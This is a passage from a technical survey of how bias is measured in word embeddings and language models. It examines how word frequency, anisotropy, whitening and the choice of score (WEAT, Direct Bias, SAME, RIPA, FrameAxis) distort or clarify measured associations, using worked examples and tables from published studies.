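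In a companion paper, *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) looked for the cause. They scaled the word vectors to unit length and found the two directions along which the vectors differed most. A word's position along both directions varied with its frequency, more clearly in shuffled text than in real text. The distortion appeared in all 78 combinations of training settings they tried, and it persisted when they replaced cosine with straight-line distance. They suggest that in shuffled text a very frequent word appears near a broad sample of the vocabulary, so all frequent words have much the same neighbours and get similar vectors.

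Vector length is therefore only part of the explanation. GloVe behaves differently from the formula behind Proposition 1. When dot products are positive, the formula shifts every neutral word towards the attribute word with the shorter vector, regardless of the neutral word's frequency. In GloVe, frequent target words shift towards the more frequent attribute word, and rare target words shift towards the rarer one.

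To see how far this could mislead a researcher, the same team deleted random sentences containing "he" from Wikipedia until the word's count fell from 11.8 million to 10,000. The count for "she" hardly changed. Because the deletions were random, the contexts in which writers used "he" stayed the same. Yet in GloVe, once "he" was rare enough, "war", "battle", "new" and "art" scored as more female than "hostess", while "lioness" could score as more male than "wrestler". Experiments with "African" and "European", and with "rich" and "poor", produced similar distortions.

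A thousandfold drop is far larger than the gap between "he" and "she" in ordinary text, so these reversals exaggerate the danger for standard gender tests. The danger is greater for tests that use personal names, because some names are vastly more common than others. Valentini and colleagues recommend choosing attribute lists with similar average frequencies or duplicating documents until the frequencies balance. Balancing all the words at once is hard when the lists are long.

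Word frequency also distorts cosine similarity in contextual models. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022) includes a regression on 2,710 pairs in which the same word is used twice with the same meaning. Each doubling of the word's frequency went with a drop of about 0.01 in the cosine between the two uses, after allowing for factors such as the word's number of senses. At that rate, a word a thousand times more frequent than another would have a cosine about 0.1 lower for the same closeness in meaning. Two uses of a frequent word therefore look too different in contextual models, whereas in static embeddings frequent words look too similar to one another, so a correction designed for one kind of model may not suit the other.

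### Rare names and regional prejudice

Word frequency can also produce a convincing but false result about society. In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) collected 1.12 billion tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas. They trained a word2vec model on a sample of a million tweets drawn equally from every area. For each area, they trained this model further on 500,000 local tweets and ran the WEAT with European American names, African American names, and pleasant and unpleasant words. They averaged the scores over five repetitions and compared them with five regional measures of racial attitudes and segregation.

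The table gives the standardized coefficients. A coefficient of 0.23 means that an area one standard deviation higher on the WEAT is, on average, 0.23 standard deviations higher on the regional measure. Results marked "n.s." are not statistically significant.

| Regional measure | No controls | Standard controls | Controlling for Black share of population | Controlling for relative frequency of Black names |
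|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit bias | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.06 (n.s.) |
| Explicit bias | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.10 (n.s.) |
| Racial resentment | −0.19 | −0.10 | −0.09 (n.s.) | −0.05 (n.s.) |
| Opposition to affirmative action | −0.23 | −0.18 | −0.12 (n.s.) | −0.08 (n.s.) |
| Residential segregation | −0.19 | −0.12 | −0.12 (n.s.) | −0.12 (n.s.) |

Without controls, the WEAT scores correlated with all five measures, though three of the correlations had the wrong sign, with areas higher in racial resentment having lower anti-Black scores. All five correlations remained significant after standard controls for poverty, education, population size and density, rural households and region. None remained significant after van Loon and colleagues controlled for how often Black names occurred relative to white ones.

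They explain this by noting that people use positive words more often than negative ones, and that embeddings place words of similar frequency near each other. So where Black names are rare in local tweets, they end up closer to the unpleasant words, whatever people write about Black Americans. Black names are rare mainly where few Black Americans live, and the size of the Black population is related to several of the regional measures.

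Van Loon and colleagues call the bias they detected "a complete methodological artifact", but their table supports a somewhat weaker conclusion. For segregation, the coefficient is −0.12 with the standard controls and stays at −0.12 with name frequency. With 214 areas, coefficients between 0.05 and 0.12 are also too uncertain to rule out a small relationship. Still, a researcher who had stopped at the standard controls would have reported a robust finding, and the shuffling test shows independently that frequency alone can create a bias score.

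### Crowded vectors

Frequency is also part of a more general problem with the shape of the embedding space. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) cites a 2018 observation by Mu and Viswanath that trained word vectors share a common mean direction and a few dominant directions, which encode frequency more than meaning. Researchers call this unevenness anisotropy. In an isotropic space, the vectors vary equally in all directions.

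Crowding raises the cosines of unrelated words. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. Adding (5, 5) to both gives (6, 5) and (5, 6), which have a cosine of 60/61, or about 0.98. The difference between the vectors hasn't changed, but the cosine now mostly reflects the (5, 5) they share. In GPT-2, Ono and colleagues found a mean cosine of 0.997 among 2,000 randomly chosen vectors, so almost any two of them look nearly identical by cosine.

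A WEAT effect size does not change when all word scores shrink in proportion, so high cosines do not distort it by themselves. The problem arises when the scores are distorted unevenly. A direction with very large variance dominates the cosine, so two words can look similar because they have similar values along that direction, even if they differ on everything a researcher wants to measure.

Not all current models have this problem. In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, Parupudi (2026) classed nine of 19 models with up to seven billion parameters as crowded, meaning that a single dimension held more than 1% of the total variance. Most models trained to embed texts for comparison were well spread, while most plain language models were crowded, with exceptions in both groups. In the well-spread models, no other simple similarity measure did noticeably better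 than cosine on standard tests of meaning. In the crowded ones, the best alternative improved the rank correlation with the correct answers by 0.055 on average, and removing the dominant directions restored most of cosine's performance. Anisotropy also varies widely among large models. *Kronecker Embeddings* reports about 60 times as much in GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as in the next most anisotropic of the six models it compares.

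### Whitening

Ono and colleagues propose correcting the space before running WEAT, with a method called ZCA whitening. It has five steps:

1. Take a large sample of vectors from the model, calculate their mean and subtract it from every vector.
2. Calculate the covariance matrix, which records how much the vectors vary along each dimension and how the dimensions vary together.
3. From this matrix, find perpendicular directions along which the variation is uncorrelated, and the variance λ along each one.
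4. Divide each vector's component along each direction by √λ, so that every direction has a variance of 1.
5. Rotate the result back to the original axes. Of all the ways to equalize the variances, this one moves the vectors the least.

In a formula, with μ for the mean, U for the matrix of directions and Λ for the matrix of variances,

z = U Λ^(−1/2) Uᵀ (x − μ)

This can reverse the sign of a score. For example, suppose that, after subtracting the mean, the vectors have a standard deviation of 10 along a direction related to frequency and 1 along a direction that separates pleasant from unpleasant words. Let the target word be (10, 2), the pleasant word (−10, 2) and the unpleasant word (10, −2). The target word has the same pleasantness component as the pleasant word and the same frequency component as the unpleasant word. Its cosines with them are −0.92 and 0.92, so its word score is about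 −1.85. Dividing the first component by 10, so that both directions have a standard deviation of 1, gives (1, 2), (−1, 2) and (1, −2). The cosines are now 0.6 and −0.6, and the score is +1.2.

Ono and colleagues estimated the mean and covariance of each model's embeddings from up to 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text. They then ran the ten original WEAT tests from 2017 on seven models, with and without whitening. The models were word2vec, GloVe, BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa (a close relative of BERT), and versions of BERT and RoBERTa with contrastive training, which pulls the vectors of matching sentences together and pushes others apart. The last column of the table gives the rank correlation between cosines and human similarity ratings for the 353 word pairs in WordSim-353.

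| Model | Mean cosine before whitening | Tests that lost significance | Tests that gained significance | Agreement with human similarity ratings, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.059 | 3 | 0 | 0.686 → 0.661 |
| GloVe | 0.192 | 1 | 0 | 0.477 → 0.586 |
| Contrastive BERT | 0.386 | 1 | 3 | 0.718 → 0.734 |
| Contrastive RoBERTa | 0.475 | 2 | 1 | 0.536 → 0.532 |
| BERT | 0.821 | 3 | 2 | 0.560 → 0.658 |
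| RoBERTa | 0.954 | 0 | 1 | 0.446 → 0.559 |
| GPT-2 | 0.997 | 2 | 3 | 0.263 → 0.620 |

Whitening brought the mean cosine to 0.04 or less in every model. Of the 70 results, 12 lost statistical significance and 10 gained it. The amount of crowding before whitening poorly predicted how many results would change. RoBERTa, with a mean cosine of 0.954, had one change, and word2vec, with 0.059, had three.

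The clearest case for whitening is GPT-2 on the test that compares musical instruments with weapons. Whitening changed the effect size from −0.87 to 1.05. The negative score would mean that weapons were more pleasant than instruments, but people and most other embeddings strongly associate instruments with pleasant words, so that score was almost certainly wrong. Whitening does not improve the score in every model, however. By the same standard, it made contrastive RoBERTa's score worse, lowering the effect size on this test from 1.47 to 0.15.

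Eight of the 12 losses were in race tests. In BERT, for example, the effect size for 32 European American and 32 African American names went from 0.55 to −0.30. The eight losses are not all independent findings, because two of the three race tests use 16 names per group and give almost the same results in most models. Whitening also did not remove the racial association from the static embeddings. In GloVe, the effect size for the test with 32 names per group fell from 0.95 to 0.24 and lost significance, but for both tests with 16 names per group it fell only from 1.32 to 0.81 and remained significant.

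Counting changes in significance is also a crude way to measure the effect. GPT-2's score for science and arts moved from −0.54 to 0.81, but it counts as stable because neither value was significant. Contrastive BERT's score on the larger race test moved only from 0.50 to 0.32, but it counts as a change because it lost significance. Ono and colleagues also report that 29 of the 70 results either changed significance or moved by more than 0.5, which better indicates how much the scores depend on the geometry.

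The improvement in word similarity, especially in GPT-2, is good evidence that whitened cosines come closer to human judgments of meaning. It doesn't show how a system treats people, because GPT-2 computes its output from the original vectors, and its later calculations can use a low-variance direction just as well as a high-variance one. Ono and colleagues leave open whether whitened scores predict a system's behaviour any better, and advise auditors to report scores from before and after whitening side by side.

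The whitened space is not necessarily the true one. Mickus and Attieh (2024), in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, show that strict isotropy is incompatible with clusters and therefore conflicts with training simple classifiers. The names of a social group may well form such a cluster. *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs* (2024) reports that whitening made the embeddings of Meta's language model Llama 2 almost perfectly isotropic, but that greater isotropy does not necessarily improve performance. According to *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025), the best degree of isotropy may depend on the task. For contextual models, Ono and colleagues estimate the correction from sentence vectors but apply it to the averaged vectors of single words, which may vary in different directions.

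### Same predictions, different cosines

Anisotropy distorts the cosines that training produces, but Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, question whether training determines the cosines at all. They study linear models of the kind used to recommend films. Each user and each film has a vector, and the model predicts a user's interest in a film from the dot product of their vectors. Doubling the first entry of every film vector and halving the first entry of every user vector leaves the dot products, and therefore the predictions, unchanged, but it changes the cosines between films.

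Word2vec has a similar structure. It learns two vectors for each word, one for the word itself and one for its role as a neighbour, and its predictions depend only on dot products between word vectors and neighbour vectors. Bias scores normally use just the word vectors. Suppose the word vectors are nurse = (1, 1), he = (1, 0) and she = (0, 1), so that "nurse" has a word score of 0. Doubling the first entry of every word vector gives nurse = (2, 1) and he = (2, 0), and the score becomes 0.89 − 0.45, or about +0.45. Halving the first entry instead gives about −0.45. If the first entry of every neighbour vector is scaled by the inverse factor, the dot products don't change, so all three versions make identical predictions.

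A model's training objective determines whether it has this freedom. Steck and colleagues compare two common ways of penalizing large values. If the penalty applies to the product of the two sets of vectors, every rescaling is equally good, and one valid solution gives any two different films a cosine of exactly zero. If the penalty applies to each set separately, the solution is unique except for rotations, which do not affect cosines. They expect similar or worse problems in deep networks but do not prove this.

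Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepts the mathematics but blames the mismatch between training and measurement. If training keeps every vector at unit length, the rescaling is no longer possible. Normalizing the vectors after training does not help, because training has already settled on a particular scaling. Bolukbasi and colleagues normalized their word2vec vectors after training.

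That makes their cosines arbitrary in principle, but training evidently doesn't choose the scaling at random, since word2vec's cosines have a rank correlation of 0.686 with human similarity ratings. Whitening also undoes any earlier stretching, because it equalizes the variance along every direction. The three versions of "nurse" would get the same score if each were whitened with the same sample of words. The score would then be reproducible, but equal variance in all directions is still a convention and need not match human meaning or the way a system uses the vectors.

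### Comparing versions of a model

The problem also arises when developers fine-tune a model (train it further on a narrower set of texts) and want to know whether this has made it more biased. Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States*, argue that SEAT scores from before and after fine-tuning are not directly comparable, because fine-tuning changes the geometry of the space. They also note that rotating the space does not change cosines. Comparing the scores is therefore misleading only if fine-tuning stretches or bends the space, so that the same gap between cosines no longer means the same thing.

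Jeliński and colleagues solve this by describing each sentence by its cosines with 1,000 fixed anchor sentences. This list of cosines is the sentence's relative representation. The original and fine-tuned models process the same anchors, so each number refers to the same anchor in both. They then measure whether sentences about a group lie closer, in straight-line distance, to positive sentences such as "This person is trustworthy" or to negative ones. The shift in bias is the difference between the fine-tuned and original models on this measure.

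They tested this on three families of open-weight language models, Llama, Mistral and Gemma. For each model, they fine-tuned one version on harmless data and another on harmful data, then blended the two in five ratios. The shift correlated with the change in biased output in 15 of 18 combinations of model, fine-tuning method and benchmark, and the strongest correlation had a magnitude of 0.84. They also measured how well each method detects increased bias, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On one benchmark with Llama, relative representations scored 0.964 and SEAT scored 0.778.

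The comparison does not establish that changed geometry limited SEAT's performance. A measure of how far the vectors moved, ignoring direction, reached 0.864 on the same benchmark. The blended models form a single series from harmless to harmful, so anything that changes steadily along the series will help to tell its two ends apart. Relative representations are also made of cosines, so their entries are nearly all alike in a crowded space. Fine-tuning that only made the space more or less crowded could therefore change the distances between these representations.

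## Measuring the strength and direction of an association

A bias score's sign should show which group a word is more closely associated with, and its size should show how strongly. The score must therefore be zero when there is no association, and its size must grow as the association grows. A given value should also mean the same thing in every embedding. Most scores in use meet only some of these conditions.

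### What the effect size measures

Researchers often treat the WEAT effect size as a measure of strength. According to *BhashaKritika* (2025), a paper on synthetic training text for Indian languages, a larger effect size indicates stronger bias. *Digital Skin, Digital Bias* (2026), a study of skin tones in emoji, uses the effect size to measure the magnitude of an association. Ono and colleagues liken it to Cohen's d, a standard measure of the difference between two groups, where 0.2 is conventionally small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

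The effect size can be large when the associations are weak but consistent, because it measures how far apart the two target sets are relative to the spread of the word scores. In the example with four occupations, the effect size was 1.90. Dividing the word scores (0.2, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.2) by ten leaves it at 1.90, because the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor as the difference between the means. The highest score is then only 0.02, which is what a word gets if its cosine is 0.31 with "he" and 0.29 with "she".

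*Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (2025) points out that raw differences ignore the variability within each gender group, which is a reason to divide by the spread. A gap of 0.03 is more convincing if the words in each set differ from one another by 0.005 than if they differ by 0.1. But a small spread only makes it more credible that a difference exists, and doesn't make the difference strong. The same paper considers the raw score, its significance and an effect size together, which avoids confusing the evidence for a difference with its strength.

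The comparison with Cohen's d is also looser than it looks. Cohen's d divides by the spread within the groups, while WEAT divides by the spread of all the target words together, which includes the gap between the sets. If the two sets are the same size, and D is the gap divided by the spread within the sets, then

d = D / √(1 + D²/4)

Small values of D are almost unaffected. A D of 0.2 gives a d of 0.199, and a D of 0.8 gives 0.74. Large values of D all give a d just below 2. In the occupation example, the spread within each set is 0.05, so D is 0.3 / 0.05 = 6, and d is 1.90. A D of 12 gives a d of 1.97. These two effect sizes look almost the same, although the second pair of sets is twice as far apart relative to its internal spread.

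An alternative is to report the raw difference between cosines. *Safety Alignment Illusion* (2026), a study of how safety in language models varies between languages, does this for targets such as "Dalit", a name for the groups at the bottom of the Indian caste system. It subtracts the target's cosine with a word like "educated" from its cosine with a word like "dirty", and treats a difference of 0.05 as statistically significant and 0.10 as extreme. A raw difference does shrink when the associations shrink. But a fixed cut-off cannot establish statistical significance, which depends on how much the data vary. The meaning of a 0.05 difference also depends on the model. In GPT-2, where two random vectors have an average cosine of 0.997, it would be very large.

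### One word in each set

If each target set contains a single word, the effect size carries no information about strength at all. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove this as Proposition 2. Let the two words have scores s₁ and s₂. Their mean lies halfway between them, so both are |s₁ − s₂| / 2 away from it, and this distance is the standard deviation. The effect size is then

d = (s₁ − s₂) / (|s₁ − s₂| / 2) = 2 or −2

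for any two words whose scores differ. (With the unbiased estimate of the standard deviation, the result is 1.41 or −1.41, which is just as uninformative.)

Only the sign of the score remains, and a researcher can change it by choosing other attribute words, as Ethayarajh and colleagues show with pairs of everyday nouns.

| Target words | Attribute words | Test statistic | d | p | Their reading |
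|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| door, curtain | masculine, feminine | 0.021 | 2.0 | 0.0 | "Door" is more male |
| door, curtain | girlish, boyish | −0.042 | −2.0 | 0.5 | Inconclusive |
| door, curtain | woman, man | 0.071 | 2.0 | 0.0 | "Door" is more female |
| dog, cat | masculine, feminine | 0.063 | 2.0 | 0.0 | "Dog" is more male |
| dog, cat | womanly, manly | 0.001 | 2.0 | 0.0 | "Dog" is more female |

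They describe the results with p = 0 as highly significant, but with only two target words the permutation test cannot show that. There are only two ways to divide two words between two sets, the original and its reverse, and p is the share of these whose statistic exceeds the original's. Reversing the sets flips the sign of the statistic, so p can only be 0, if the original statistic is positive, or 0.5, if it is negative. Even the "inconclusive" result depends only on the order of the attribute words. Listing "boyish" before "girlish" changes the statistic to +0.042 and p to 0, and "door" is again more male. If ties count, as in May and colleagues' version of the test, p is 0.5 or 1, so a test with one word per set can never be significant.

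In standard tests, the effect size is not fixed in advance. The gender tests that Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, adopt from Caliskan and colleagues have eight words in each set, which allows thousands of divisions. Proposition 2 is therefore no objection to the published WEAT results. The door and curtain example is still relevant in one respect, because replacing "man" and "woman" with "masculine" and "feminine" reversed the result. Zhang and colleagues found the same kind of reversal for "surgeon". Longer attribute lists average out some of this variation, but a researcher who tries enough lists may still find one that gives the desired sign.

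### Two requirements for a bias score

Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Properties of Cosine Based Bias Scores for Word Embeddings*, the published successor to their 2021 draft, state formally what a score needs in order to quantify bias. They count a word that ought to be neutral as biased if it is on average more similar to one group's attribute words than to another's. A set of words is biased if at least one word in it is. They then set two requirements:

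- A score is *magnitude-comparable* if its highest and lowest possible values do not depend on the attribute words, for a given number of target words. Different models place the attribute words differently, and this should not change the scale.
- A score is *unbiased-trustworthy* if it takes its "no bias" value exactly when every target word is equally similar to all the groups.

None of the original scores meets both.

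| Score | Magnitude-comparable | Unbiased-trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| WEAT word score | No | Yes |
| WEAT effect size | Yes | No |
| Direct Bias | Yes | No |

The word score is zero exactly when the two average similarities are equal, so it is trustworthy. Its scale is the problem. Let â be the average of the unit vectors in A, and b̂ the average of those in B. Then

s(w, A, B) = cos(w, â − b̂) × |â − b̂|

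Since a cosine is at most 1, the highest possible word score is |â − b̂|, the distance between the two averages. This distance is 1.41 in the two-dimensional example and would be 0.8 if "he" and "she" had a cosine of 0.68.

For 25 pairs of gender words, Schröder and colleagues report distances from 0.198 in DistilRoBERTa, a compressed version of RoBERTa, to 1.123 in the large version of BERT. They also report 5.206 for XLNet, which cannot be right, because two averages of unit vectors are never more than 2 apart. Perhaps they didn't scale the vectors to unit length, in which case the other figures are doubtful too, though the formula holds either way.

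The WEAT effect size has a fixed range, from −2 to 2. But it can be zero even when every word leans towards a gender, for example when the scores are 0.2 and −0.2 in both X and Y. It is undefined when every word has the same score, whether 0 or 0.2, because the standard deviation is then zero. WEAT detects only the stereotype that the researcher specified, that X goes with A and Y with B.

A fixed range, the property called "magnitude-comparable", also does not guarantee that equal scores reflect equally strong associations. The effect size has a fixed range, yet it is 1.90 for two sets of associations that differ tenfold. Schröder and colleagues describe the property as necessary but not sufficient for comparing models.

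Schröder and colleagues used DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, to score job titles that are stereotypically male or female. With a small selection of titles, the two groups were more cleanly separated than with a larger selection, but the effect size was lower. To see how this can happen, suppose that X has scores of 0.3 and 0.1, and Y has scores of −0.1 and −0.3. The sets are completely separated, and the effect size is 1.79. If X instead has nine words at 0.1 and one at −0.1, and Y has ten words at −0.1, one word in X has the same score as every word in Y. Yet the effect size is 1.81, because the scores within each set vary so little.

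In GPT, the 2018 predecessor of GPT-2, male and female titles had similar word scores and the effect size was low. Schröder and colleagues accept that a large difference between effect sizes may still indicate a real difference in bias. They conclude that WEAT can confirm a bias but should not be used to quantify one.

### When the gender direction points the wrong way

Direct Bias fails the second requirement because of how it finds its direction. Schröder and colleagues prove this with two word pairs in two dimensions. For example, let group A's words be a₁ = (−1, 2) and a₂ = (−1, −2), and let their counterparts in group C be c₁ = (1, −2) and c₂ = (1, 2). Both A words are on the left and both C words are on the right, so the horizontal direction separates the groups. But the words differ more vertically, and Direct Bias uses the first principal component, which follows the largest variation,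 so it picks the vertical direction, (0, 1).

A neutral word at (0, 1) has cosines of 0.89 and −0.89 with the two A words, and the same with the two C words, so its average cosine with each set is 0. Its word score is 0, but its Direct Bias is 1, the maximum. A word at (1, 0) has a cosine of −0.45 with both A words and 0.45 with both C words. Its word score is −0.89, the largest magnitude possible here, but its Direct Bias is 0.

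The second word, at (1, 0), is the better evidence because it leans towards C in both pairs and Direct Bias misses it. Schröder and colleagues describe the first word as equidistant from the words in each pair, but it is much closer to a₁ than to c₁, and much closer to c₂ than to a₂. These two strong associations cancel, but one could reasonably want a score to detect them.

This can only happen if the word pairs differ in direction. In the Google News embedding their directions were largely similar, since the first component accounted for most of the variation among the ten pairs Bolukbasi and colleagues used. In BERT, Schröder and colleagues found very low correlations between the directions of their 25 pairs. The first component mostly reflected two outlying pairs, and excluding them gave a component that better represented the other 23. Anyone using Direct Bias on a contextual model should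 first compare the directions of the individual pairs.

### The SAME score

A natural repair is to divide the word score by its own maximum. Schröder, Schulz and Hammer (2022), in *The SAME Score*, propose a measure that does this:

SAME(w) = s(w, A, B) / |â − b̂| = cos(w, â − b̂)

This measure runs from −1 to 1 in any embedding and is zero exactly when the word score is zero. For a set of words, the average of the absolute values gives the overall strength. Two other versions keep the signs. "Skew" is the signed average, which shows whether the words lean towards one group overall. "Stereotype" is the spread around that average, which shows how far different words lean in different directions.

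The table applies these to four occupations. The first two are in X and the last two are in Y. As before, "he" and "she" are √2 apart.

| Word scores | WEAT effect size | SAME, average size | SAME, skew | SAME, spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.1, −0.1, −0.2 | 1.90 | 0.106 | 0 | 0.112 |
| 0.02, 0.01, −0.01, −0.02 | 1.90 | 0.011 | 0 | 0.011 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | Undefined | 0.071 | 0.071 | 0 |
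| 0.2, −0.2, 0.2, −0.2 | 0 | 0.141 | 0 | 0.141 |

With a single pair of attribute words, SAME matches existing measures. It gives "nurse" a score of −0.141, the same as the projection on he − she, and the average absolute score across words equals Direct Bias computed with that direction. SAME and Direct Bias differ when the lists are longer, because SAME uses the difference between the two lists' averages instead of a principal component. In the counterexample, that difference is horizontal, so the word at (0, 1) scores 0 and the word at (1, 0) scores −1.

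A common range still doesn't give a value the same meaning in every model. If vectors in n dimensions point evenly in all directions, their average absolute cosine with any fixed direction is about √(2 / (πn)), which is 0.046 for 300 dimensions and 0.029 for the 768 dimensions of the smaller BERT. The Direct Bias of 0.08 that Bolukbasi and colleagues reported for 300 dimensions is less than twice what an arbitrary direction would give if the vectors were spread evenly. In real embeddings they are not, so researchers would have to measure this baseline, for instance with word pairs that have nothing to do with gender. Dividing by |â − b̂| can also magnify noise. If the two averages are only 0.2 apart, an error of 0.01 in the word score becomes 0.05.

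### RIPA and the training text

SAME still divides by the lengths of individual word vectors, which is how differences in word frequency can produce a score for a neutral word under Proposition 1. The relational inner product association (RIPA) of Ethayarajh and colleagues leaves the vectors at their original lengths and scales only the direction:

RIPA(w) = w · (x − y) / |x − y|

A positive value means that w is more strongly associated with x than with y, and a negative value means the reverse. With several pairs, the first principal component of their differences replaces the single difference, as in Direct Bias.

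For word2vec, RIPA can be read as a statement about the training text. The derivation has five steps:

1. Training pushes the dot product of the word vector w and the neighbour vector of x towards PMI(w, x) − log k, where k is a constant set in training. Assume that the fit is perfect.
2. Subtract the same expression for y. The term log k cancels, which leaves PMI(w, x) − PMI(w, y).
3. PMI(w, x) is log [p(w|x) / p(w)], where p(w|x) is the share of w among the words near x. The overall frequency p(w) also cancels, so the difference is log [p(w|x) / p(w|y)].
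4. Assume that every neighbour vector is the same multiple, λ, of the corresponding word vector. Then w · (x − y) equals this logarithm divided by λ.
5. Divide by |x − y|.

The result is

RIPA(w) = [1 / (λ |x − y|)] × log [p(w|x) / p(w|y)]

The first factor is the same for every word w. Suppose it is 1/3 and "nurse" makes up 1 in 1,000 of the words near "he" and 4 in 1,000 of those near "she". The logarithm of 1/4 is −1.39, so with x = he and y = she the RIPA is −0.46. A ratio of 1 to 16 would double it to −0.92. A word that makes up the same share of the words near "he" as near "she" gets zero, however much more common "he" is in the text. The strength and direction of a RIPA therefore have a definite meaning, unlike those of a cosine of 0.1.

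The assumptions are demanding, because an embedding with a few hundred dimensions cannot reproduce all the co-occurrence statistics of a large text. Ethayarajh and colleagues use this imperfect fit to ask how much of a word's gender association comes from the text and how much from the embedding. Because the distance |x − y| can also be calculated from co-occurrence counts under the same assumptions, with one more constant, α, they could calculate the RIPA each word would have if the fit were perfect and compare it with the RIPA of the actual vectors. They did this for word2vec trained on Wikipedia, averaging over ten gender pairs. Negative values indicate a female association.

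| Words | Expected from the text | Measured in the vectors |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | −0.190 | −1.047 |
| housekeeper | −0.132 | −0.927 |
| doctor | −0.135 | −0.059 |
| architect | −0.063 | 0.162 |
| queen | −0.365 | −0.826 |
| king | 0.058 | 0.200 |
| 68 stereotyped words, average size | 0.253 | 0.450 |
| 164 words gendered by definition, average size | 0.231 | 0.522 |
| 200 other words, average size | 0.125 | 0.119 |

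"Nurse" is more than five times as female in the vectors as in the text, and "architect" changes from slightly female in the text to male in the vectors. A random sample of 200 other fairly common words was, on average, no more gendered in the vectors than in the text (p = 0.84). Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the amplification to shared contexts. When an embedding cannot fit every co-occurrence count exactly, words that share contexts can end up closer together than their direct co-occurrence would predict.

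The expected values depend on λ and α, which Ethayarajh and colleagues set to 1 and −1 as estimates, so the "five times" figure is uncertain. A wrong constant probably doesn't explain the contrast between the groups of words, since it would rescale the expected values of all three groups in much the same way. The selection of words is a more serious concern. The stereotyped and definitional words came from analogies that Bolukbasi and colleagues had generated with another word2vec embedding. Words chosen because they were strongly gendered in one embedding are likely to be strongly gendered in another, so a different list of stereotyped words might show less amplification.

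Ethayarajh and colleagues also argue that RIPA hardly depends on which word pair is used, so "king" and "queen" would work as well as "man" and "woman". This follows if the pairs form exact analogies, meaning they all have the same difference vector. But Zhang and colleagues found that only about a quarter of occupations leaned toward the same gender with all ten standard pairs, which suggests that the difference vectors of real pairs are often not similar enough.

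RIPA has no significance test because word vectors do not preserve the number of occurrences behind an association. A ratio of 4 to 1 could come from 4,000 and 1,000 occurrences or from 4 and 1. WEAT has the same limitation, so confidence intervals for the association in the text have to be calculated from the counts.

### Direction and intensity in whole texts

A score for a whole text has to combine many words, and words that lean in opposite directions cancel out. Kwak, An and colleagues (2020), in *FrameAxis*, deal with this by calculating two numbers. Their subject is framing, the way a text emphasizes one aspect of an issue, such as the legality of immigration. They take a pair of antonyms, for example "legal" and "illegal", and give each word a score c(w), its cosine with the difference between the two antonym vectors. If the word occurs n(w) times in the text, then

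bias = Σ n(w) c(w) / Σ n(w)

intensity = Σ n(w) (c(w) − B)² / Σ n(w)

where B is the bias of the whole collection to which the text belongs. Bias has a sign and shows which antonym the text leans towards. Intensity has no sign and shows how much the text uses words that are far from the baseline on either side.

Let B be zero, and compare three texts of two words each:

| Word scores | Bias | Intensity |
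|---|---|---|
| 0.5, −0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The first two texts have the same bias, although the first is full of relevant words and the second has none. If the antonyms were "he" and "she", the first text could be a story about stereotypically male soldiers and stereotypically female nurses, which would look neutral on the signed average alone. The third text has the same intensity as the first because intensity measures distance from the collection's baseline. The spread in SAME, by contrast, would be zero for the third text.

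Kwak and colleagues also calculate how large the values would be by chance. They draw 1,000 random samples from the whole collection, each the same size as the text, and subtract the samples' average from the observed value. They call the result an effect size, but unlike WEAT's effect size, it stays in the original units, so it shrinks when the associations weaken.

In news headlines on immigration, conservative outlets leaned towards "illegal" more than liberal outlets did, and had higher intensity on the legal-illegal pair. For restaurant reviews, Kwak and colleagues showed crowd-workers the ten antonym pairs with the largest effects and ten random pairs, and asked which set better described the reviews. The workers chose the top-scoring set 87.5% of the time for bias and 75% for intensity, where guessing would give 50%. The test is lenient because many of the 1,621 available pairs, such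 as "religious" and "irreligious", have little to do with restaurants.

FrameAxis still relies on cosines from a pretrained embedding, so it inherits their distortions. In the GloVe embedding it uses, "food" has a cosine of 0.43 with "savory" and 0.16 with "unsavory", so the word would shift even a complaint about the food towards "savory". Kwak and colleagues remove such topic words by hand. The scores also reflect vocabulary rather than attitude, which is a harder problem. The immigration headline that leaned most towards "illegal" was "U.S. to Stop Deporting Some Illegal Immigrants", which reports a more lenient policy.

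### Gender that remains off the gender direction

Projection, Direct Bias, SAME and RIPA all measure gender along one direction. Gonen and Goldberg tested how much gender information such measures miss by examining two embeddings from which researchers had tried to remove it. One was the Google News embedding as modified by Bolukbasi and colleagues, who removed the component along the gender direction from gender-neutral words. The other was GN-GloVe, a variant of GloVe trained to concentrate gender information in the last number of each vector, so that users can drop that number.

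They first took the 500 most male and 500 most female words according to the original projection, leaving out words that are gendered by definition. They then used k-means, a standard algorithm, to sort the 1,000 vectors into two clusters without any information about gender. In a second test, they trained a classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 most gendered words and used it to predict the former gender of the other 4,000. In a third, they counted how many of a word's nearest neighbours had originally leaned male and correlated this count with the word's own original projection.

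| Test | Google News, original | Google News, repaired | GloVe, standard | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match the original gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Correlation with male neighbours | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |

Random guessing would score about 50% in the first two tests. After the repair, "nurse" is no longer closer to female words such as "she", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Removing one direction out of 300 barely changes the similarity between most pairs of neutral words.

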